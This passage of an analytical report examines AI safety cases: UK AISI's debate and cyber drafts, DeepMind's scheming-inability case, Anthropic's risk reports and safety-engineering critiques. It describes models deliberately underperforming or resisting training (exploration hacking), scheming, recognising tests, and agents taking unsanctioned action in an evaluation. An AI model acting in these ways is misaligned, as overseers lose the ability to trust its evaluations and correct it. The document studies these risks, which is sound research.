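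In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project to pay for such work. Debate features heavily in the project's list of questions, but UK AISI explained that this reflected what its teams had worked on so far and not a judgement that debate mattered most. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries, and the project shortlisted 101 before choosing the first 60. The three grants that the institute singled out for description show how far the programme had spread beyond debate:

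- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict. This bears on whether training will reach the intended equilibrium.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems.
- LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It is an alternative route to honest AI.

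Companies that might one day have to write an alignment safety case are helping to pay for the research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute said in February 2026 that applications for another round would open that summer, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely and that it expects to offer other academic grants.

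Two of the sketch's four authors, Irving and Pfau, have since moved on to help found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people on alignment within two years, with debate as one of several approaches. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote when he announced he was leaving the institute, Irving says that none of the bets he will be working on is all that likely to succeed alone.

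### Which gaps have narrowed

The problem of obfuscated arguments has narrowed the most. In June 2025, a month after the sketch, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate and proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover, even one that uses obfuscated arguments. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not explosively more as problems get longer, provided each claim splits into only a few subclaims. This limit is serious because the bound on the estimator's computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, and with ten subclaims that factor alone is about a billion.

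The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the revised paper is dated July 2026. The sketch uses a proof that the protocol works as the evidence for an essential claim, so a developer who had relied on the 2025 version would have had a broken safety case without knowing it. Proofs can be wrong, like any other evidence, so a safety case that depends on one needs a plan for revising it.

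Even the corrected theorem has conditions that are hard for a developer to meet. Suppose each claim has a stability number of 4 and the debate goes five levels deep. To guarantee an error rate below 0.001, the theorem requires debaters whose scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, are within about 0.00000005 of the best they could achieve. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim, and the argument must be stable, on all but about 5 questions in 100 million. No test of practical size could confirm such figures. Real debaters might do well without meeting these conditions, which are sufficient but may not be necessary. The developer would then be relying on experiments rather than the proof.

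A newer protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the guarantee. The second debater can object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the first debater then loses. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, favouring those the conclusion depends on most, so it never needs to know which subclaim is false. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If the first debater says that two-thirds do and the claim is false, checking one of those supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a lie. If it says that only 50 do, one wrongly counted paper could change the conclusion, so the second debater can object and win.

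Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover it faced. Li and colleagues expect the new arrangement to be much easier to train. Their guarantee also covers each question, not only the average over many. This matters for the sketch's fourth claim, because an agent that is honest on average could still lie on the few questions where lying does the most damage.

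However, the protocol may need many debates to catch a lie. With a stability number of 4 and five levels, a liar might lose only about one debate in 1,000, so a developer would need roughly 3,000 debates on a question to have a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is still far less work than checking every branch, which would take more than nine billion judgements if each claim rested on 99 papers. But if the developer ran only one debate per question, training would reward honesty only very weakly.

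Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can ask for human verdicts but cannot see how people reach them. Buhl and colleagues had hoped that a future form of debate would not need stability. For debates that split claims into subclaims, the proof rules this out unless someone finds a method that can examine how people reach their verdicts. The problem is better understood than in 2025, but the practical question behind the blank evidence box is still open, because neither proof shows how many real research questions have stable arguments.

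Both proofs also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, so progress on human error has to come from experiments. When the sketch appeared, debate had helped judges mainly in experiments where the debaters could see information that the judges could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests something closer to what the sketch requires. It reports that, in fields where answers can be checked, weaker AI judges tell right answers from wrong ones better after a debate than when they see only the answer or hear only one side. The paper presents this as a test of one narrow precondition of the sketch, and the sketch's agent would often work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

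*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is also mildly encouraging, because honesty is unlikely to be a winning strategy if models argue just as well for claims they think are false. But a model's beliefs can be wrong, and training could teach it to lie more persuasively.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improves human verdicts but has mixed effects on those of weaker AI models. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Neither model had been trained to imitate human judges, whereas the simulated judge in the sketch would be. Still, these results suggest that a developer cannot assume the simulated judge will respond to arguments as a person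 would, which the sketch requires.

Exploration hacking looks more serious than it did in 2025. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the experiments that the alignment team had asked for, in which researchers trained models to hold back selectively. The models then resisted further training on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still performing well on related tasks. Because the researchers had taught them to do this, the result shows that resistance can work, not that it arises by itself. The paper also found that leading models can reason openly about suppressing their own exploration when they know enough about their training, and do so more often when they pick up this knowledge indirectly from their surroundings. An agent working in the datacentre where its developer retrains it might learn a lot about its training this way.

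Developers now have better models for testing an exploration guarantee, but still no robust way to provide one. The progress on debate depends on solving this problem. When announcing Resolution, Irving, Pfau and their co-founders wrote that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

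## Which premises the drafts put forward, and whether the mission explains them

In the debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues called the missing exploration guarantee a major gap and left two other evidence boxes blank, so readers can see where the argument is unfinished. Other premises have no box at all. For example, neither the sketch nor the cyber template includes a claim about the company's safety culture, though both arguments could fail if the company ignores its own rules.

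A premise is in the foreground if the authors argue for it or openly mark it as unsupported, and in the background if they take it as given or put it out of scope. The institute's public mission might explain which premises the authors foreground, but so might their own interests or the limits of the science. Comparing the drafts with safety arguments written by AI companies helps to distinguish these explanations.

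### How the two drafts treat their premises

The labels in the table are an interpretation, because the authors of the two drafts did not sort their premises this way themselves.

| Premise | Cyber template | Debate sketch |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Out of scope | Assumed; the authors do not define "unacceptable outcomes" |
| The list of dangers is complete | Assumed in three places, supported in three others | Argued for, with expert input and red-teaming as suggested evidence |
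| The tests or judges are sound | Argued for; data on human performance marked as lacking | Argued for, and marked as one of the hardest parts |
| The model is not holding back | Argued for, mainly from fine-tuning | Marked as missing (the exploration guarantee) |
| Small errors do not change the conclusion (stability) | Does not arise | Marked as missing |
| Commercial incentives do not distort the case | Named as defeaters | Not mentioned |
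| Value judgements | Out of scope, as part of setting acceptable risk | Out of scope; the agent gets only factual questions |
| How likely misalignment is | Largely out of scope, because the template covers misuse | Out of scope |
| The datacentre is secure | Does not arise | Assumed |
| The company has a sound safety culture | Not mentioned; the institute's accompanying post leaves it to a full safety case | Not mentioned |

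Goemans and colleagues make six claims that a list is complete. They suggest outside assessments or expert input as support for three of them and offer no evidence for the other three. Buhl and colleagues make fewer such claims and suggest evidence for each. None of that evidence exists yet, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Experts who agree that a list is complete may also all have overlooked the same danger.

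The blank boxes in the debate sketch all concern technical questions, such as whether research questions have stable arguments. Most of the questions the drafts exclude or pass over are about who decides and how companies behave. The main exception is company incentives, which the cyber template lists among its defeaters. Some of the exclusions also let people who disagree about the danger use the same sketch. Buhl and colleagues, for example, take no position on how likely misalignment is and ask only how a developer could argue robustly that one particular system is not misaligned.

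### Where government and outside reviewers come in

Goemans and colleagues suggest that government officials might assess whether the developer has listed every major kind of risk, help it watch for new attacks, and tell it about attack methods that states keep secret. Only a government can do the last of these. For much of the rest, a developer could turn to private bodies, including Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which organisations exchange warnings about cyber threats. Independent reviewers would read the test reports and transcripts, and auditors might check the developer's management against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

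Outsiders have a much smaller part in the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues say a developer should ideally show that it will follow its own deployment rules, "for example by committing to regular external verification". The sketch's limit on how much harm the agent can do depends on those rules, which include resetting the datacentre after every run. An outside inspector would presumably need records of every reset and every round of retraining, but Buhl and colleagues do not say who would do the inspecting or what the developer would have to hand over.

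The institute's mission does not easily explain how the drafts treat government. Government has no role in the argument of the debate sketch, which the institute's staff wrote without outside co-authors. It has three roles in the cyber template, whose lead author worked at a think tank. The subject probably accounts for much of the difference. Intelligence agencies know things about cyberattacks that companies do not, but they have no such advantage in judging whether a model has learned to debate well.

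### Four explanations and what they predict

The authors explain particular choices, such as refusing to put a number on acceptable risk, but they don't explain in general why they give some premises more prominence than others. The four explanations below are inferences from published documents.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The institute's public mission | Arguments that any developer can reuse and outsiders can check, with the gaps showing |
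| The authors' own research | Most detail on methods the authors work on, and least on matters outside their field |
| The state of the science | The same gaps in arguments that companies write |
| Dependence on voluntary cooperation | Few demands that companies would resist, such as fixed risk limits or inspections of management |

The authors most likely chose debate because of their own research, since Irving had helped to invent it. Buhl and colleagues name two rival ways to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, amplification and recursive reward modelling. They also say that a developer could argue for alignment from tests of a model's behaviour or from an understanding of its internal workings. The experimental evidence of 2025 did not single out debate.

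That explanation does not extend to the cyber template, which Irving also co-wrote but which does not involve debate. And a researcher who only wanted to promote a favourite method would not have left the evidence for its central steps blank. The blanks may have helped Buhl and colleagues draw up a research agenda, and the institute later funded work on such problems. Grants can fund mathematical work on stability, but they do not make a company's managers more careful. This may partly explain why the technical gaps are so prominent and the organisational ones are missing, though nobody involved has said so.

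### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined the case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers spent about one day a week on it for three months.

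Phuong and colleagues' argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, according to tests on proxy tasks.

If both parts are true, the conclusion follows, and the company only has to show that one ability is missing. The danger is that the first part may be false. If a model could do severe harm without great stealth, a low score on the stealth tests would prove little, even if the company ran them well.

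The reviewers gave two examples of harm that required no stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a mistake in new software led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. Both were accidents, so they do not show how easily a model could get a deliberately harmful change past its supervisors.

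The examples still weaken one of DeepMind's premises, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues described their evidence for it as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

#### What the company left undefined

The reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm because the safety case did not contain one. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had written that deciding whether a harm is severe "is the purview of society". The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues similarly leaves others to determine the acceptable level of risk. A company and a team with government authors therefore both left the most political question to others, so the public mission does not set the cyber template apart on this point. A wish to keep companies cooperative isn't needed to explain the omission either,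 since DeepMind was writing about its own model.

The state of the science only partly explains the omission, because a developer can define severe harm as 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses without being able to calculate how likely such harm is.

Several other gaps could have been filled without new research. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, or whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools and long-term memory that staff might attach to it. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers thought the gaps in the case reflected the state of the field and were not specific to Google DeepMind. That seems fair for the problems with testing, but generous for facts that the company could have written down.

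They also wanted the case to include the conditions that would make it invalid. The argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities. One of these is situational awareness, which the developer is trying to build because it makes a product more useful. Goemans and colleagues handled this better, since they ask for a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change.

#### The gaps that recur

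The reviewers asked whether the test tasks captured the right abilities, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether that failure would carry over to real use. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to do harm once deployed. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

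The cyber template has the same weak points, and the exploration guarantee is a related problem in training. A company with no public mission ran into the same difficulties on a different subject, as one would expect if they come from the science rather than the institute's mission.

The clearest difference is in the side-claims. Goemans and colleagues wrote one for every main step in their argument, even where they had no evidence to support it, while the reviewers found that some were missing from DeepMind's argument. The difference fits a mission to write arguments that outsiders can check. It also fits the method Goemans and colleagues chose, because their template draws on work by Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers. The reviewers were therefore judging DeepMind's case partly by a standard that Goemans and colleagues had set out to follow.

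Like the institute, Phuong and colleagues disclosed weaknesses in their own argument. They named some defeaters, including doubts about human oversight, and published their tests. But the reviewers argued that tests alone cannot justify releasing a system able to cause severe harm, and that the company must also give evidence about its processes and organisation. The same objection applies to both of the institute's drafts.

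### Anthropic's sketches and risk reports

Anthropic published three sketches of parts of a safety case in 2024, and Goemans and colleagues cited them that November. The sketches concerned models that would reach ASL-4, a high level on the company's scale of risk. So companies also publish unfinished arguments about future models. Doing so may do little harm to their business, since a sketch does not delay a product that is ready for sale.

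Arguments about existing models have higher stakes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed models the company had already deployed, as practice for duties that its safety policy might later impose. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The company followed this with two larger reports in 2026.

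In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment makes eight main claims. They include elements of all three kinds of argument that the institute divided between its drafts:

- The models probably lack strong covert abilities, which is an inability argument.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. This is an alignment argument.
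- Safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment, which is a control argument.

A company that combines arguments may still have a safety case if one of them fails. But readers must work out how much each argument contributes before they can tell how serious a failure would be.

Anthropic also makes a separate claim about completeness, that its threat modelling is sufficient. The cyber template gives less prominence to the three completeness claims that Goemans and colleagues leave unsupported. Among the limitations, Anthropic says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger covert abilities. The institute's mission can't be the reason these premises are prominent, because a company emphasises them too.

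#### Evidence that only a developer has

Part of Anthropic's case rests on experience with its own earlier models. The institute could leave room for such evidence in its drafts but could not supply it, and outsiders would find it hard to check. For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic gives four lines of support. It rates each as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and argues that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the four are largely independent, but if one blind spot affected both the checks on earlier models and the latest assessment, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

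Anthropic also defines what counts as too dangerous, and can change that definition. Between the two 2026 reports, it updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also reorganised its argument. In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), the corresponding section was called "Sabotage" and began with what the company's experience and training methods would suggest. Over the same period, the company's rating of the risk rose from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers comparing the reports have to separate changes in the models from changes in how Anthropic argues.

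A shared template would make that easier, and the influence of the institute's mission is clearest here. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or refute. Anthropic's report is highly structured, but it uses Anthropic's own structure rather than a shared one. Customers also lack safety arguments they can reuse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a hypothetical robotics company that wants to write product code with an AI agent. The company could build its own safety argument more easily if the model's developer supplied one for the model, but they report that developers do not currently do this.

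Cotra also puts some of the blame on the science, saying there is no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. A template would make companies' answers easier to compare, but it would not give them a way to measure this.

#### METR's reviews

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the August argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or on training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

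The reviewers' confidence therefore rested mostly on what the model was unable to do, an argument that had already stopped working for the best models in cyber security. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

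METR had more access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind that judgement. Outside review had already affected this part of Anthropic's argument. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated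 research, and it expected Anthropic to publish changes.

Both of the institute's drafts rely on outside reviewers, but neither specifies whether those reviewers may publish their findings. A developer could fill in the cyber template with an "independent review" that it had the power to suppress. The institute depends on companies for confidential access to models and safeguards, so it may have had reason to avoid the subject, even though a public body might be expected to insist on the right to publish. Of everything in the drafts, this omission best fits the explanation based on voluntary cooperation, but nothing in the drafts shows whether it was deliberate.

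### How far the mission explains the drafts

| Premise | The institute's two drafts | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as too much risk | Left to others or undefined | Severe harm undefined | Set and revised by the company |
| No danger is missing | Partly assumed | Rests on two abilities being necessary | Argued for as a separate claim |
| The model is not hiding its abilities | Argued for in one draft, marked as missing in the other | No proof | Partly argued for, with doubts listed as limitations |
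| The company will act responsibly | Incentives named in one draft | No organisational evidence | Review process and monitoring described |

The institute's mission explains the form of the drafts better than it explains their premises. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template that any developer could fill in, while the companies wrote about their own models. Where the drafts and the company documents lack the same evidence, the state of the science is usually the simpler explanation. But the state of the science does not explain why so many authors avoid saying how much harm is too much. A research body with no regulatory powers may think it has no authority to decide, while a company may prefer not to commit itself.

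It is harder to tell whether the wish to keep companies cooperative shaped the drafts. The drafts include no fixed risk limit and no inspection of safety culture, as one would expect if it did. But companies leave both out of their own arguments too, and the drafts also contain material that companies are unlikely to have asked for. Goemans and colleagues name commercial pressure as a threat to the argument, and Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that no company can yet produce. The warning about commercial pressure appears in the draft with outside co-authors and not in the one the institute's staff wrote alone. That may matter, but with only one draft of each kind, it could easily be chance.

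The documents being compared are also not fully independent. Buhl, Hilton and Irving worked on both of the institute's drafts. Phuong and Bloomfield both commented on the cyber template before Phuong led DeepMind's case and Bloomfield reviewed it. Similar gaps might therefore arise because people in a small field learn from one another, and not only because they face the same scientific obstacle. The documents also differ in purpose. Anthropic was assessing models it already used, so it had to reach a verdict, whereas the institute could stop where it lacked evidence.

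None of the published documents shows what the institute's authors considered and then dropped. Earlier drafts of the cyber template, with the comments from company staff, would be better evidence than a comparison of more finished texts of whether anyone softened the template.

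## Safety engineers' objections to templates and to state authorship

Safety engineers want the company, not its regulator, to write the safety case, partly because people discover a system's weaknesses by having to argue that it is safe, and partly because a regulator can more easily reject an argument it did not write. The institute's drafts conflict somewhat with both reasons.

### Why the company writes the argument

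After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain's Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 required operators to write a safety case for each installation and barred them from running it until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted the case. Engineers call this a goal-setting regime because the law states the result a company must achieve, and the company shows how it will achieve that result at its own site.

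In the nuclear industry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation similarly treats the duty holder as legally responsible for the safety case and its adequacy in its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). It expects a manager who runs the plant to own the case and to understand its argument and the operating limits that follow from it. It also expects operators and maintenance staff to help write and review the case, which might otherwise describe the plant as it was designed and miss how it has aged or changed.

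The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) leaves the format and level of detail of a safety case to the company, but it publishes the principles its inspectors apply and nine numerical targets for risk. A company that meets the targets must still show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. ONR's list of common mistakes in safety cases includes treating a met target as proof of ALARP.

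The cyber template divides the work almost the other way round. Goemans and colleagues supply the argument and leave somebody else to set the acceptable level of risk. Their argument has no step like ALARP, so a model that scores just below the threshold passes even if its developer could reduce the risk further with a cheap safeguard.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review, published in 2009. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his finding that the aircraft's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his conclusion that a careful safety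 case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how this happened. The aircraft's manufacturers wrote the whole case without the people who flew or maintained the Nimrod, very few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled.

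Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Authors used "the same, repetitive, mechanical format", gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. He also endorsed a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, that elaborate diagrams make authors and readers overconfident. Kelly's examples included the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, which both of the institute's drafts use.

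A template could easily encourage these habits, but the Nimrod case failed because its writers did not seriously consider that the aircraft might be dangerous, not because they had filled in a standard template. A template might have helped if it had made them answer specific defeaters, such as fuel reaching a hot pipe, but it would have made things worse if it only let them produce the same paperwork faster.

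The review also proposed a form of state authorship, but its reasoning favours having the developer's own engineers write the safety case for an AI model. Haddon-Cave recommended that the "Regulator/Services" write and maintain the cases themselves, under the new name of "Risk Cases", and stop outsourcing them to industry. The armed forces used the aircraft, and he wanted crews and maintenance staff to have a major role. The institute neither builds nor runs the models its drafts are about, and the nearest equivalent of those crews is the developer's engineers.

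The military kept using models and checklists even after this review. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for aircraft, includes a five-part model, a checklist for describing how an aircraft will operate, and a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. The regulator had strong reason to distrust formulaic safety cases, but it evidently thought that authors still needed a guide to writing them.

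### What happened when a regulator supplied part of the case

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids into patients, provide the clearest test of official help. After receiving many reports of injuries and faults, the FDA, the American agency that clears medical devices for sale, recommended that manufacturers submit a safety case with each application. It issued this guidance in draft in 2010 and in final form in December 2014.

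The FDA encourages manufacturers to reuse the high-level structure of earlier safety cases, but it expects every newly developed pump to have its own case. It does not prescribe a format, but it lists four broad hazards that every manufacturer should address, such as delivering the wrong dose. It also provides eight tables of more specific hazards with possible causes, from kinked tubes to children tampering with the pump. Manufacturers must then look for hazards the tables leave out, and the FDA recommends a separate argument that this search was thorough. That argument serves much the same purpose as the side-claims about completeness in the cyber template.

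According to Medtech Insight's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010), the FDA thought that manufacturers' first safety cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful. The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* reported that Richard Chapman, who ran the branch that reviewed the pumps, also said that preparing safety cases was slowing down applications.

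The FDA then studied 30 infusion pump applications it had received between April 2010 and August 2012. Its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications. Manufacturers took longer to answer the agency's questions, but the agency's own review time did not change significantly.

These figures do not show whether patients were safer. A manufacturer might have won approval by improving its pump or by explaining the same pump better. Injuries and recalls would be better evidence, and the FDA does check safety case arguments against data from pumps already on sale. A body that judged AI safety cases would need a similar check, because the number of developers completing the template could rise without their models becoming safer.

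Published templates have also helped engineers share methods. Goemans and colleagues, for example, drew on the templates that Robin Bloomfield and his co-authors published for autonomous systems in 2021. Such reuse can spread omissions from one field to another as easily as good habits.

The table shows how differently three public bodies have divided the work.

| Body | What it supplies | What it leaves to the company |
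|---|---|---|
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Safety principles, numerical targets and an example structure | The argument, its format and its level of detail |
| FDA | Broad hazards and examples of their causes | The argument, its format and the search for other hazards |
| AI Security Institute, in the cyber template | The argument, with example attackers and exercises | The threats, tests and scores |

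The FDA could write its tables because pumps had already failed in hospitals and homes. In 2024, nobody had a comparable record of harm from frontier AI, which may be why Goemans and colleagues offered more on the structure of the argument than on the list of dangers.

### Whether the drafts argue too late

The most detailed criticism from safety engineering comes from Feakins, Habli and Morgan at the University of York. They start with the usual reason for adopting safety cases, given by Buhl and colleagues among others, which is that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. The York researchers reply that this is a good reason only if AI researchers also adopt the methods those industries use. If AI researchers borrow little more than the name, success in other industries is not evidence that the approach will work for AI.

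That success is less certain than the argument makes it seem. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), which Habli co-wrote, left open which research methods could show that safety cases are effective. The FDA's pilot is a rare attempt to measure their effects, and it measured the approval process more than safety.

The York researchers mainly object that frontier AI safety cases begin too late. Developers finish a model, test it, and argue that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for instance for bird strikes, but most of their safety argument concerns design choices. Feakins and colleagues want AI companies to record such choices too. A company might explain why it removed some data from training, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to follow.

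The cyber template is among the works they cite, and their criticism applies to it, because the developer starts with a finished model and says almost nothing about how it was made. Goemans and colleagues could reply that a model's history hardly matters if the model cannot do the harmful thing, but a developer can rarely be certain of that from tests alone. Knowing how the model was trained would help reviewers judge whether it might be hiding an ability or would gain one with a little more training. The institute's incident in July 2026, when agents took unsanctioned action during an evaluation, also shows that a safety argument about deployment can come too late.

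The charge does not fit the debate sketch, because the sketch's argument rests on how the developer trains the agent. The York researchers do not cite the sketch for this charge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do take for granted the company's earlier decision to build an agent capable of sabotaging its research. A nuclear-style safety case would include the alternatives the company considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

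Feakins and colleagues also criticise Hilton and colleagues at the institute for proposing a separate safety case for each stage of development. One such case would cover pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. They fear that this would hide how one stage affects the next. Nuclear practice does not support such a broad objection. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a valid safety case for each stage in a plant's life, from design to decommissioning, as long as each takes account of the stages before and after it. A case for pre-training could meet that condition by listing what later teams must check or leave unchanged.

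The York researchers' objection about organisations is better supported. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that evidence about a company's culture matters only for less capable systems. They argue the opposite, since a careless company can do more damage with a more capable model. Nuclear inspectors treat safety culture, staffing and the use of contractors as fundamental to producing a sound safety case, but neither of the institute's drafts includes a claim about any of them.

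### A claim without an argument

The most specific objection is to C2.2, the cyber template's claim about novel attacks. Feakins and colleagues say that Goemans and colleagues put evidence directly under the claim, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it.

This objection reveals a gap in the argument. A developer could have all the monitoring and emergency procedures that the template suggests and still react too late to stop a novel attack from doing enormous damage. An explicit argument would have to compare how quickly the developer can respond with how quickly an attack can cause harm. Researchers later attempted this comparison with a seven-day response plan they invented for the claim.

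Goemans and colleagues have a partial answer, because they list the speed of harm as a defeater, and a careful reader could work out the missing argument from that. The institute can also reply that it published the template as a proof of concept. That is a fair reply to complaints that the template is incomplete, but a weaker one to a fault in its structure, because every developer who fills in the template will copy the fault. A company that tried the template on a real system in good faith could have left out the comparison without noticing.

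### When a template becomes a rule

Feakins and colleagues also warn against turning safety case arguments into fixed rules, since a safety case should change as the system and its surroundings change. They are criticizing a suggestion in Clymer's 2024 paper that some arguments could become hard standards, not the institute's template, which developers are free to restructure. The warning became more relevant to the institute in October 2026, when it said that best practice it develops with companies could later feed into formal technical standards.

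The York researchers do support some standards. They would like AI to have something like the integrity levels that carmakers use under ISO 26262, an international safety standard. Engineers assess how dangerous a failure would be and then reduce the risk as much as that danger requires. A similar standard for AI would specify how demanding developers' safety requirements should be without prescribing their arguments.

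The safety engineers' own example, an argument about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, groups safeguards by whether they apply during development, at deployment or afterwards. The engineers also recommend a hazard log, which records each danger and what the company did about it, and a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. These additions would give reviewers a much better record of decisions than the cyber template does.

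It would not solve the lack of evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. If a rate of 1% carried over to real use, a model that handled a million tasks would scheme in 10,000 of them. Nobody can say whether that is acceptable without knowing how much harm each instance could do.

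ALARP does not settle the question either. The York researchers observe that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, the severity of the risk would seem infinite, and they offer ALARP as a way to manage this. But if the harm really were infinite, no precaution would cost too much, so a developer applying ALARP could never stop adding more. Somebody would still have to set a limit, and the institute's drafts avoid doing so.

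Another difficulty affects their proposal and the institute's drafts equally. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers have usually kept safety and security apart because an attacker behaves differently from a faulty part. A criminal using a model might look for gaps in its safety case, and so might a scheming model. Records of past failures are therefore a less reliable guide for AI than for pumps or aircraft.

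### Whether writing a safety case distorts reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which helped to write the control sketch, but he is sceptical of safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. This could happen because an employee whose job is to show that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, and may stop looking once the diagram is complete.

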